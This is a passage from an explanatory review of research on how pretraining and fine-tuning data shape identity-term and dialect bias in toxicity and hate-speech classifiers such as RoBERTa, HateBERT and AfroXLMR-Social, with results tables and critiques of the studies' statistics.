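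To measure the pretrained model's bias against a term, they had RoBERTa fill the gap in sentences like "gay people are ___", took its 20 likeliest words and scored how negative those words were. To measure the finished classifier's bias, they took its false positive rate on acceptable comments that mention the term and divided it by its false positive rate on all acceptable comments. A value of 3 for "gay" would mean that the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments with that word three times as often as harmless comments in general. (The formula printed in the paper appears to have its labels reversed, and as it stands it would count missed toxic comments.)

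The most drastic change was to replace RoBERTa's weights with random numbers, which amounts to skipping pretraining. Other runs added random noise to the model's word representations, or left the model alone and removed comments with identity terms from the task data. The table shows the correlation between each resulting classifier's biases across the 50 terms and those of the ordinary classifier. A correlation near 1 means that both over-flagged the same terms.

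| Change | Correlation with the ordinary classifier's biases |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise added | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise added | 0.78 |
| No pretraining | 0.64 |
| Toxic comments with identity terms removed | 0.99 |
| All comments with identity terms removed | 0.93 |
| No pretraining, and all comments with identity terms removed | 0.09 |

The classifier without pretraining started from random weights, which contain no stereotypes, but it still had much the same biases as the ordinary one. It can only have learned them from the labelled comments, which is strong evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. Noise and random weights reduced the median bias a little, but the largest biases, including the one against "gay", stayed the same or grew. The comparison is not entirely fair, because without pretraining accuracy fell from 94.3% to 67.4%, too low for any platform to use. The version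 with uniform noise is more informative because it was still 93.1% accurate.

Steed and colleagues also tried SentDebias, which finds the directions in a model's representations that encode a bias such as gender and subtracts them. It reduced the pretrained model's bias, but the classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times more often from biographies with "he" than from those with "she". They reported this result only for occupations. *Thesis Distillation* (2023) describes a similar test on toxic comments, with SentDebias applied to BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. There too, changing the fine-tuning data made the classifiers fairer than changing the pretrained model did. In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) got the best results by fine-tuning on data balanced across the identity groups.

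### How much each source contributes

Steed and colleagues then used regression to estimate how well each source of bias predicted false positives. Across all the pretrained versions of the toxicity classifier, a one-standard-deviation increase in the pretrained model's negative sentiment towards a term was associated with 3.7% more false positives. A 10% rise in toxic mentions of the term in the fine-tuning data was associated with 6.3% more. They concluded that the fine-tuning data plays a much larger role than the pretrained model's bias.

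For toxicity, the paper's appendix supports a weaker conclusion. More than half of the observations behind those two figures come from models with added noise, which probably makes the measured sentiment less meaningful. In the unmodified RoBERTa, the version a moderation team would use, the same two changes were associated with 5.9% and 6.5% more false positives, a difference well within the margin of error.

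If the task data explained the link between the pretrained model's bias and the false positives, the estimate for the pretrained model should shrink once toxic mentions are added to the regression. The estimate changed sign for occupations but stayed at 0.57 for toxicity. However, a different measure of the pretrained model's bias, with one observation per term, gave a smaller estimate that was not statistically significant. Adding toxic mentions also raised the explained share of the variation between terms from 7% to 29%. The labelled comments probably matter more, but pretraining seems to add some bias that they don't account for.

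Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated most of these experiments with BERT and 25 identity terms and got the same main result. The finding is therefore less likely to be specific to RoBERTa, but it could still be specific to the datasets, because they used the same two tasks.

### Why removing mentions didn't help

Removing every comment containing "gay" from the labelled data stopped a classifier from learning to flag the word, but only if the model had not been pretrained. The ordinary pretrained RoBERTa kept nearly all of its biases and even classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic.

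Steed and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned from the web that people often use "gay" as an insult. Its representation of the word would then resemble its representations of other insults. When fine-tuning teaches the classifier to flag those, it starts to flag "gay" as well, although no labelled comment contains the word. A model with random weights starts without this resemblance, so it doesn't learn to flag "gay" if the word never appears in the task data. Even a few mentions in that data were enough to give the model the usual biases.

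Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, show with a simple example why a bias can survive when the task data doesn't mention it. Take a classifier that multiplies each feature of an input *x* by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability *p*. For an example with the label *y* (1 for toxic, 0 for acceptable), each training step changes the weights in proportion to

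(*y* − *p*) × *x*

If the features are words, *x* has a zero for every word that the comment doesn't contain, so training on that comment doesn't change those words' weights. Suppose pretraining left "gay" with a weight of 2 towards "toxic". If no labelled comment contains the word, its weight will still be 2 after fine-tuning, however many comments there are. In a real language model, words share weights, so the same reasoning applies only in part.

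In experiments on image classifiers, researchers planted a bias by putting a small yellow square on some of the dog pictures in a large training set, then fine-tuned the model on other sets of pictures without squares. Adding a square to a test picture still caused extra errors, though the effect was weaker when they fine-tuned the whole network than when they fine-tuned only its last layer. They then added squares to pictures of every class in the fine-tuning data, so that a square no longer predicted anything. With this change, fine-tuning the whole network removed the bias, but fine-tuning only the last layer did not.

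Salman and colleagues found a similar result with a subtler bias. They trained a model on photographs in which the old people were mostly men and the young people mostly women, then retrained its last layer on equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age. The model still tended to classify men as old. Images are only indirect evidence about text, and most biases are harder to isolate than a yellow square. Still, *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, cites a consistent earlier finding that bias from pretraining affected vision models only when the fine-tuning data was scarce or biased.

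This could explain why balanced data helped Elsafoury and colleagues while removing mentions did not help Steed and colleagues. Fine-tuning on many harmless comments about gay people trains the model to treat the word "gay" differently, but a dataset without the word provides no such training signal. A moderation team that wants fewer false positives on "gay" would therefore do better to add harmless examples than to delete the hostile ones.

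Balancing doesn't always work, however. When Steed and colleagues also evened out the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation, the classifier barely changed. The dataset's creators had already deleted the pronouns, so the model must have relied on other words that suggest gender, such as "mother". Baksi and colleagues deleted the 75 words that BERT represented as most similar to "he" or "she" from the biographies, and this reduced the bias for every occupation.

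### Training the model further before the task

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa further on partisan text, a more natural way to change a pretrained model than adding noise. They collected left-leaning and right-leaning news articles and Reddit posts in roughly equal amounts and removed anything a classifier marked as hateful. They then fine-tuned each version of the model on the same hate speech data with the same settings.

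Overall results hardly changed. On one of the two hate speech datasets, the four partisan versions had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on hateful posts and the accuracy on acceptable posts) between 88.3% and 88.8%, and the original RoBERTa had 88.7%. The models differed more when the researchers split the results by the group under attack.

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
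|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Latino people | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Both left-leaning versions were better than both right-leaning ones at detecting hate against women and Black, Muslim, LGBTQ+, Asian and Latino people. For example, the right-leaning versions missed a post that complained about "race mixing with asians". The right-leaning versions caught a joke about priests abusing children that the left-leaning ones missed. Feng and colleagues report that right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting hate against white people and men. The scores support this for white people but not for men, for whom one right-leaning version scored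 highest and the other lowest.

Most of these differences are only one or two percentage points, and the group scores have no margins of error. The differences also show that a large change in the pretrained model can have little effect on the classifier. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa six points on a social scale from −10 to 10, from moderately conservative to moderately liberal, based on its answers to a political questionnaire. Even so, the hate speech results suggest that training on ordinary news and forum text can affect which groups a classifier protects.

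Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, altered RoBERTa with labelled posts instead. They first fine-tuned it on one hate speech dataset and penalised it for relying on identity terms, which they measured by how much its prediction changed when they deleted the term. They then discarded the layer that makes the final decision and fine-tuned the rest on a second dataset without the penalty.

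The table shows how far the false positive rates for different identity terms were from the overall rate on a large set of template sentences, so lower values are fairer. The posts came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

| Training | Gab, then other Gab posts | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the second dataset only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
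| Ordinary fine-tuning on both datasets | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Penalty on the first dataset only | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Penalty on the second dataset only | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

When both sets of posts came from Gab, much of the penalty's benefit survived the second round of fine-tuning. When they came from different sites, most of the improvement over a single round appeared even without the penalty, so it probably came from the extra hate speech data. Applying the penalty to the final task worked much better in every case. A platform that can debias its own fine-tuning should do so, and shouldn't assume that a model someone else has debiased will stay debiased after further fine-tuning.

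Jin and colleagues' result is more favourable than the SentDebias result, perhaps because their method changed what the model used to recognise hate speech, and the second task was also hate speech recognition. They found that the model relied less on identity terms after the penalty, and that the second round of fine-tuning tended to change that reliance less. SentDebias only adjusts representations, and the model can easily learn a new way to use them during fine-tuning.

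### Equal accuracy and unequal fairness

Experiments like these often compare one altered model with one original, and chance can produce large differences between them. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned 14 pretrained models on comments from news sites and on posts from Twitter and Gab. They measured the gaps in true positive and false positive rates between texts that mention religion, race or gender and texts that don't, and took the larger gap. Models with similar accuracy differed in this gap by up to 0.10 on the news comments and 0.15 on the social media posts.

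Fine-tuning starts with random weights in the last layers and takes the examples in random order. When Baldini and colleagues changed only the random seed that controls both, the balanced accuracy of one large model, DeBERTa, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 on the social media posts, but its gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A team that fine-tunes once and picks the most accurate model could easily get one of the least fair versions without noticing.

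The 14 models differed in architecture, size, training method and pretraining text at once, so Baldini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of any one factor. Size explained little of the difference in fairness. On the news comments, more fine-tuning data continued to reduce the gap after accuracy had stopped improving, which again suggests that a large task dataset can override some of the bias from pretraining.

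Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, varied both the pretrained model and the task data. They fine-tuned mBERT, pretrained on 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, pretrained specifically for Bengali, on each of 19 datasets of Bengali text labelled as positive or negative. They then tested the resulting 38 classifiers on thousands of sentences that expressed different identities, many of them in pairs that differed only in the identity. Sentiment analysis uses the same methods as moderation, though it is a different task, and comparing the classifiers can show whether a dataset produces the same bias in different models.

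| Identity compared | Datasets with the same direction of bias in both models | Opposite directions | No consistent bias in at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Hindus and Muslims | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Indians and Bangladeshis | 7 | 4 | 8 |

These counts, from Das and colleagues' comparison of sentiment scores, suggest that neither the task data nor the pretrained model alone determines a classifier's bias. Fine-tuning on one dataset led both models to favour Indians, while fine-tuning on another led mBERT to favour women and BanglaBERT to favour men. The models favoured the same gender on 9 of the 13 datasets where both had a clear bias, but this is weak evidence that the task data determines the bias. Most of the classifiers favoured men, so two unrelated sets of classifiers would have agreed on about 8 of the 13.

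The study reports only one fine-tuned classifier for each combination. Given how much the seed mattered in Baldini and colleagues' experiments, some of the reversals may be due to chance rather than the pretrained model. With so many test sentences, even a tiny average difference can be statistically significant, so the number of biased classifiers doesn't show how large the biases were.

### Prompting leaves the weights as they are

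When a platform moderates by prompting a model, it has no labelled dataset that could override the model's earlier training. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied prompting with four models from the Llama, Mistral and Falcon families. They used sentences such as "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was running late" and checked which person the model matched to the pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was "he" than "she".

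They first compared the probabilities the model gave to the two occupations as continuations of the text, then presented the same choice as a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples. The biases in the two set-ups had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. In a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, but it was as low as 0.69 for religion and 0.47 for sexual orientation. The models had already gone through instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. Versions of Mistral and Falcon without it gave similar results for gender, so the correlation doesn't depend on that step.

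Biases can shrink even when the correlation is high. If a model's biases for three occupations fall from 30, 20 and 10 points to 15, 10 and 5, the correlation is 1 although every bias has halved. Similarly, the largest Llama model's average bias fell from 22% to 10% with a plain prompt. Prompts meant to reduce bias had uneven effects. One that steered the model towards facts and away from stereotypes cut the smaller Llama model's average bias from about 27% to 6%, but the correlation stayed above 0.9 in Mistral and Falcon.

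Sivakumar and colleagues say their result contradicts earlier work on fine-tuning, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies tested for bias. Sivakumar and colleagues compared the same weights on the same sentences with the same measure, so a strong correlation is not very surprising. Steed and colleagues used different measures before and after fine-tuning and still found a correlation of 0.59 for toxicity in the unmodified RoBERTa, which Sivakumar and colleagues would classify as moderate bias transfer. Steed and colleagues rejected the bias transfer hypothesis because changing the pretrained model had little effect on the classifier. Sivakumar and colleagues never changed the pretrained model, and they explicitly make no claim about causes.

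Bias from pretraining is probably a bigger concern for a prompted model than for a classifier fine-tuned on a large, balanced dataset, because a prompt doesn't change any weights. However, deciding whom "she" refers to is very different from deciding whether a post breaks a rule. A written policy gives a model much more guidance than those questions did, and the models in the experiment are much less capable than those that platforms can use now.

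### Group mentions and dialect

Nearly all of these experiments test what happens when a text mentions or attacks a group, so they provide much less evidence about posts written in a group's own language. Steed and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to bias against African American English (AAE). Developers can list, delete or balance identity terms because each is a single word. The drummer's post from Atlanta contains none, and the classifier gets it wrong because it misinterprets the grammar and idiom of the whole sentence.

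Pretraining may well matter more for dialect than for group mentions. Jin and colleagues found so few AAE posts in their labelled datasets that they considered error rates on them unreliable. Fine-tuning on a dataset with almost no AAE can't do much to correct a model whose pretraining corpus, like C4, also contained almost none. It could even make the bias worse, because words like "killing" appear in labelled posts, often in real threats. None of these studies tested this directly by pretraining two models with different amounts of AAE and fine-tuning both on the same posts.

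The Bengali study did include some dialect differences. Bangladeshis usually call water *pani*, while Indian Bengalis call it *jol*. One of the mBERT classifiers scored the sentence "Water is an important element of the environment" 0.98 with *pani* and 0.11 with *jol*, on a scale where 1 is the most positive, even though the sentence mentions no group. In their main results, Das and colleagues combined sentences that differed in word choice with sentences that named a nationality, so it isn't clear how common such score gaps were.

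Jin and colleagues ran the only test on AAE. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one set of labelled tweets while training it to hide each tweet's dialect from a second classifier, then fine-tuned it on another set in the ordinary way. They tested it on a large collection of AAE tweets and counted every flag as a mistake, assuming that few of the tweets were abusive. The model flagged 18.8% of the tweets, compared with 21.2% after ordinary fine-tuning alone. When they debiased the model only on the final dataset, the share rose slightly.

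The improvement may have little to do with debiasing. When the researchers added hate speech from Stormfront to the first round of training without debiasing, the share was 18.9%. Freezing the debiased weights so that the second round couldn't overwrite them raised the share to 35%. The test had no mainstream English tweets for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining 19% was due to dialect.

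## Continued pretraining on social media and community text

A moderation team can't redo a model's original pretraining, but it can continue pretraining the model on text in a language variety that the model handles badly, such as African American English (AAE). This requires no annotators, which is a big advantage in languages where few people have been trained to label posts.

### Predicting hidden words

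BERT, RoBERTa and similar models learn by filling gaps. A program hides about 15% of the tokens in a text at random, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of being the hidden one. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which is the average over all hidden tokens of

−log *p*(hidden token | visible text)

The loss is low when the model gives the right tokens high probabilities. The text already contains the right tokens, so nobody has to label anything.

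Suppose the program turns the drummer's post into "My cousin go stupid on them drums, he be ___ it". The missing word is "killing". If the word appeared mainly in crime reports in the model's earlier training data, the model is likely to give it a low probability here, and training on the error adjusts the weights slightly. After enough posts like this one, the model should represent "killing it" as something people write about musicians they admire.

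Continued pretraining normally changes weights throughout the model but not the tokeniser, so if the tokeniser splits the Quechua word *rimanqakuma* in the wrong places, it will still do so afterwards. After continued pretraining, the team adds a new final layer and fine-tunes the model on labelled posts as usual.

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) introduced the terms DAPT and TAPT in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. For DAPT, they continued training RoBERTa on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews. The loss on unseen biomedical papers fell from 1.32 to 0.99, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose from about 27% to 37%. The loss on news, which RoBERTa's original corpus already included, rose slightly.

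"Don't Stop Pretraining" (Gururangan et al., 2020) continued training RoBERTa on text from four domains, then fine-tuned each resulting model on two classification tasks from its domain. The gains were largest where the text was least like RoBERTa's original corpus. For example, the score for identifying why one computer science paper cites another rose from 63.0 to 75.4, while the score for sorting news by topic stayed at 93.9. Training on an unrelated domain usually made the model worse than no extra training. Extra training on computer science papers, for instance, lowered the score for detecting partisan news from 86.6 to 76.4. None of the eight tasks was moderation, but the result suggests that when a moderation model is adapted this way, it matters whose posts it is trained on.

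For task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT), Gururangan and colleagues went through the task's own training texts 100 times, hiding different words each time. TAPT was nearly 60 times faster than domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) on a task with 500 examples, and it gave better results on five of the eight tasks. DAPT followed by TAPT worked best on nearly all eight. But TAPT on one task's text tended to hurt performance on another task, even in the same domain. A model adapted to the text of one biomedical task scored 80.4 on the other, while ordinary RoBERTa scored 81.9.

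Moderation datasets often consist of posts found by searching for slurs, so TAPT would mostly make a model more familiar with such posts. It can't supply a dialect that the dataset lacks. Gururangan and colleagues also tested an alternative to DAPT that searches a large collection for the texts most similar to the task's examples. It matched DAPT on the citation task with far less text, but if the labelled posts contain almost no AAE, the texts most similar to them probably won't contain much either.

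### HateBERT and the banned Reddit communities

HateBERT, one of the filters that Stranisci and colleagues tested, is the first well-known use of the method in moderation. To build it, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) continued training BERT on about 1.5 million English posts from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. They wanted text rich in abuse without searching for swear words, because such a search would miss politely phrased abuse. Only about 17% of the posts contained a word from their list of offensive terms.

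Continued pretraining changed how the model fills the gap in "Women are ___". BERT's most likely words were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's were "stupid", "dumb" and "idiots".

After fine-tuning, HateBERT detected abuse better than BERT on two of three tweet datasets. Its macro F1 was 0.765 to BERT's 0.727 on AbusEval, and 0.516 to 0.480 on HatEval, which covers hate against migrants and women. On OffensEval the difference was 0.006, within the variation between runs. AbusEval and OffensEval contain the same tweets with different labels. OffensEval counts any profanity as offensive, while AbusEval counts only language that insults a person or group. BERT presumably already recognised swear words well enough, so the extra training helped more with telling insults from mere swearing.

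Almost all of HateBERT's additional training text came from one banned Reddit community. Of the 1,492,740 posts that Caselli and colleagues collected, 1,465,531 (98%) came from r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking fat people. r/misogyny supplied 390 posts, and a forum devoted to hatred of Black people supplied 16. HateBERT's gain in detecting hate against migrants and women therefore probably came from learning a general style of insult rather than the particular things people say about those groups. Caselli and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and were collecting more posts from other communities to correct it.

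They call the model "intrinsically biased" and recommend human supervision for any system built on it. Hostile associations can help a classifier recognise abuse, but they may also lead it to flag harmless posts, as Steed and colleagues' regressions suggested. HateBERT seems an especially poor starting point for judging the Nairobi aunt's compliment, "You have grown so fat, marriage suits you!"

Caselli and colleagues say that the fine-tuned versions don't flag too much, and some of their results support this. When they fine-tuned on AbusEval and tested on HatEval, the share of flagged tweets that really were hateful rose from 54.5% with BERT to 56.5% with HateBERT. But that share covers all tweets, so it could rise even if HateBERT wrongly flagged more harmless posts about women or fat people. Despite its extra training, HateBERT also did worse than BERT and missed more of the abuse when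 both were fine-tuned on HatEval and tested on the other two datasets.

### Fourteen African languages

A model for a less-resourced language may have learned a very formal version of it. Belay and colleagues note that the available text in many such languages tends to be religious, which is little help with posts on X. They continued training AfroXLMR, a multilingual model that other researchers had already adapted to African languages, on 3.56 million sentences they had collected, about half from X and half from news sites. The mix varied greatly between languages, with 866,689 sentences in Zulu, nearly all from news, and 8,681 in Twi, all from X.

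The resulting model, AfroXLMR-Social, was tested on AfriHate, a collection of tweets that annotators labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. The table gives macro F1 for the 14 languages with published results.

| Language | Sentences in the new corpus | Macro F1 before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 76,151 | 53.4 | +24.5 |
| Xhosa | 354,959 | 50.9 | +8.3 |
| Oromo | 93,016 | 67.2 | +6.9 |
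| Tigrinya | 212,172 | 50.2 | +5.7 |
| Igbo | 53,667 | 82.8 | +5.3 |
| Amharic | 633,634 | 73.5 | +5.0 |
| Kinyarwanda | 89,511 | 75.3 | +3.5 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 116,358 | 64.9 | +2.8 |
| Algerian Arabic | 0 | 43.4 | +2.6 |
| Twi | 8,681 | 46.9 | +1.5 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 165,712 | 75.1 | +0.5 |
| Somali | 169,335 | 55.7 | −0.02 |
| Swahili | 46,834 | 91.5 | −0.3 |
| Hausa | 671,672 | 81.6 | −0.8 |

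The mean rose from 65.2 to 69.8. Yoruba accounted for 37% of the total gain, and without it the mean gain falls from 4.7 points to 3.1. Belay and colleagues write that every language improved, but scores for Hausa, Somali and Swahili fell slightly. These drops are too small to show that the training did harm. But Hausa had more new text than any other language in the table, so a large amount of text doesn't guarantee a benefit.

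The Yoruba result looks fragile. When Belay and colleagues followed DAPT with a round of TAPT, the Yoruba score was only 54.8, almost back to where it started. The extra round may have erased what the model had learned, but it changed the score by only a few points in most languages, so an unusually lucky run or a misprint is also plausible. The paper also reports inconsistent averages for AfroXLMR-Social on AfriHate. Besides 69.8, it gives 70.6 in a summary and 68.8 in a comparison with other models. All three exceed the original model's average, so the overall gain is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

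The model's score on Algerian Arabic rose 2.6 points, although the new corpus contained no Algerian Arabic. The Moroccan Arabic text may have helped, or the model may have learned something about how people write on X in any language. The latter could also explain some of the gain in the other languages, and that part wouldn't be evidence that the model became more familiar with each language.

Unlike Gururangan and colleagues, Belay and colleagues used TAPT by continuing pretraining on unlabelled text from a different task, such as sentiment or emotion analysis, before fine-tuning on hate speech. Without DAPT, this raised the average score on AfriHate by less than one point, which fits the earlier finding that TAPT mainly benefits the task whose text it uses.

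AfroXLMR-Social also did better than the large models in the comparison, which classified the tweets from a prompt without labelled examples. It averaged 68.8, compared with 63.5 for GPT-4o and 62.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These results don't isolate the effect of continued pretraining, because AfroXLMR-Social was also trained on thousands of labelled posts. The prompted models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

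After adaptation, the scores still ranged from 46.0 for Algerian Arabic to 91.2 for Swahili, nearly as wide a range as before. Some of the difference may come from the datasets, because tweets can be harder to label in one language than in another.

### Web forums in four languages

*Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) uses text from a large European web crawl instead of one platform. To find conversations, Dang et al. kept pages whose URLs contained words such as "thread", "forum" or "reply". They continued training BERT on 2.78 million of these texts in English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese, then fine-tuned and tested it on 16 hate speech datasets.

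Average macro F1 rose from 71.6 to 73.1 with labelled posts from seven of the datasets, and from 81.5 to 82.1 with labelled posts from all 16. The abstract gives a gain of about 3%, which is higher than either result. The published scores have no margins of error, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. But a smaller gain with more labels makes sense, because unlabelled text should matter less when there are more labelled examples. A team that already has tens of thousands of good labels in a language would probably gain little from continued pretraining on a general web crawl.

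On a Spanish test set, nearly all of the ability to detect hate speech came from Spanish labels rather than continued pretraining. About 17% of the unlabelled pretraining texts were in Spanish, but the seven datasets used for fine-tuning contained no Spanish posts. Under these conditions, continued pretraining raised macro F1 from 36.9 to 38.6. Because 43% of the test posts were hateful, a classifier that flagged nothing would score about 36. When Dang and colleagues added Spanish labels, the score was 79.0 with continued pretraining and 78.6 without it.

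They also tested HateBERT, which did worse than BERT on average whether fine-tuned on the seven datasets or all 16. On AbusEval, where Caselli and colleagues had found HateBERT's largest advantage, the two models were nearly equal after fine-tuning on all the English datasets. In Vietnamese, HateBERT scored 67.4 against BERT's 72.2 after fine-tuning on the seven datasets. Training only on English posts may have overwritten some of what the model had learned about other languages, though the comparison would be unfair if the two had started from different versions of BERT. A platform that adapts one model for all its users should check the languages the added text doesn't cover as well as those it covers.

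### Further training that makes the gap wider

Continued pretraining can also make a model less familiar with the language of minority communities. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested methods for making GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, less likely to produce abuse. One was DAPT on online comments that annotators had judged non-toxic, which was meant to make GPT-2 gradually forget the toxic language it had learned from the web.

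The researchers measured perplexity on tweets in AAE, versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, and tweets that mention minority groups. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each next token. Lower values are better, and a perplexity of 62 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 62 equally likely tokens.

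| Tweets | Perplexity before | After DAPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, white-aligned English | 70 | 222 | 3.2 times |
| Non-toxic, white-aligned English | 62 | 156 | 2.5 times |
| Non-toxic, AAE | 193 | 540 | 2.8 times |
| Non-toxic, mentioning minority groups | 129 | 425 | 3.3 times |

GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) made the ratio slightly larger. DAPT did more damage on mentions of minority groups. Perplexity rose as much on harmless tweets about gay people or Muslims as on the toxic tweets the training was supposed to affect.

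Xu and colleagues blame the labels used to select the training comments, although the training itself used no labels. Annotators often mistake African American English (AAE) for abuse, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so keeping only the comments labeled "non-toxic" removes a disproportionate share of both AAE and identity terms. The blocklist had a similar effect on C4.

The explanation is plausible, but the DAPT result alone doesn't establish it. Perplexity also rose a lot on harmless white-aligned tweets, and Xu and colleagues suggest this was partly because the model was trained on comments and tested on tweets. Training GPT-2 on an unfiltered sample of the same comments would have shown how much of the damage came from the filtering. The researchers did find similar gaps with methods that steer GPT-2 while it writes, and these relied on the same labelled comments.

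In a separate test, crowdworkers compared how GPT-2 continued the first half of a tweet before and after detoxification. The detoxified versions did worse on AAE than on white-aligned English, and tended to change the subject when continuing AAE tweets. Neither test involved a moderation decision. Still, a platform that filters its community text with a toxicity classifier before continued pretraining could easily repeat the mistake, because it would discard many of the posts the model most needs.

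### The labels still decide what counts as hateful

For fine-tuning, the loss on each labelled post is

−log *p*(annotator's label | post)

The hidden-word loss doesn't use abuse labels, so continued pretraining can't make up for annotators who mistook the drummer's praise for abuse. Greater familiarity with AAE could even increase the bias, because a model that easily recognises the habitual "be" can learn to treat it as a sign of abuse if the labels are biased against AAE.

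The linguist Sidney Wong and colleagues have used continued pretraining to detect anti-LGBTQ+ comments in several kinds of English and in Indian languages. *cantnlp@LT-EDI-2023* (Wong, Durward and colleagues, 2023) describes their entry in a competition to classify YouTube comments as homophobic, transphobic or neither. They continued training XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, on 50,000 tweets per language, choosing tweets sent from India in 2019 to match the place and time of the comments.

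The F1 score for Tamil rose from 0.70 to 0.93, but the English, Hindi and Malayalam scores changed by no more than 0.02. The Hindi score fell from 0.93 to 0.92, although the paper reports an improvement in every language. The competition used a weighted F1, in which the most common class counts most. About 95% of the Hindi training comments were neither homophobic nor transphobic. If the test comments in each language had the same mix as the training comments, a classifier that flagged nothing would have scored about 0.92 in Hindi and about 0.68 in Tamil. The original Tamil model may therefore have flagged almost nothing, and its low score could be due to a failed training run as much as to a lack of Tamil tweets.

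Many people in India write their languages in Latin letters, so the team also trained versions on data in which software had converted some of the tweets to Latin script. This raised the Hindi score to 0.97 and made no difference for Tamil. In a harder, seven-class version of the task, it lowered the Tamil score from 0.90 to 0.80. Software may not spell words the way people do, so real mixed-script posts would be a better test.

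Wong (2024), in *Sociocultural Considerations in Monitoring Anti-LGBTQ+ Content on Social Media*, gave two classifiers the same continued pretraining on 120,000 unlabelled tweets but different labels. For one classifier, members of LGBTQ+ communities had labelled English comments on YouTube videos about LGBTQ+ topics in India. For the other, crowdworkers, who often disagreed, had labelled tweets that researchers found by searching for slurs and other terms.

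Continued pretraining raised F1 on the anti-LGBTQ+ class from 0.58 to 0.64 with the YouTube labels and left it at 0.69 with the Twitter labels. The improvement may come from a single comment. Wong kept 5% of the 4,946 YouTube comments for testing, which is about 247, and only about 14 of those would have been anti-LGBTQ+. Catching 7 of the 14 with 3 false alarms gives an F1 of 0.58, and catching 8 with 3 false alarms gives 0.64. Catching 9 with 5 false alarms also gives 0.64, but the model would then be wrongly flagging more harmless comments, on videos where many commenters may be LGBTQ+ themselves.

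Wong then ran both classifiers on tweets sent from 12 countries between 2018 and 2023. The classifier trained on YouTube labels flagged about 50 times as many tweets as the one trained on Twitter labels. It flagged a higher share in India, Pakistan, Ghana, Kenya, Malaysia and the Philippines than in Britain, Ireland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Twitter-label classifier showed the opposite pattern. Both used the same base model and unlabelled tweets, so the difference almost certainly came from the labelled posts.

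Nobody had labelled the tweets from the 12 countries, so the comparison can't show which classifier was right. Wong's inspection of the flagged tweets suggests that both had serious faults. The classifier trained on slurs flagged many tweets with ordinary words such as "like", "Mike" and "Dylan", apparently because they share letters with "dyke". The other flagged many tweets that mention God or the Bible, some of which may have been religious but not hostile. Continued pretraining prevented neither problem, even though the unlabelled tweets used for it presumably contained many harmless uses of these words.

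Studies of continued pretraining mostly report overall F1, so they rarely show whether the remaining errors affect the same people as before. Feng and colleagues are a partial exception because they reported separate scores for each targeted group when testing their partisan versions of RoBERTa. A better test would report the false positive and false negative rates for each community's own posts before and after the extra training. For AAE, that would mean testing on tweets labelled by AAE speakers and on comparable tweets in mainstream English.

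### Borrowing labels from another language

A team with few labelled posts in one language might use labelled posts from another. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) tested this in *When Does Hate Transfer?* They fine-tuned the multilingual model Llama 3 separately on labelled posts in each of 14 languages, then tested each version on all 14. Sometimes this worked nearly as well as training on the target language. The version trained on Indonesian posts scored 79 on Persian, one point below the Persian-trained version.

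Training one model on all the languages together helped some and hurt others.

| Test language | Own labels only | All labels from every language | Equal numbers from every language | Selected group of languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |

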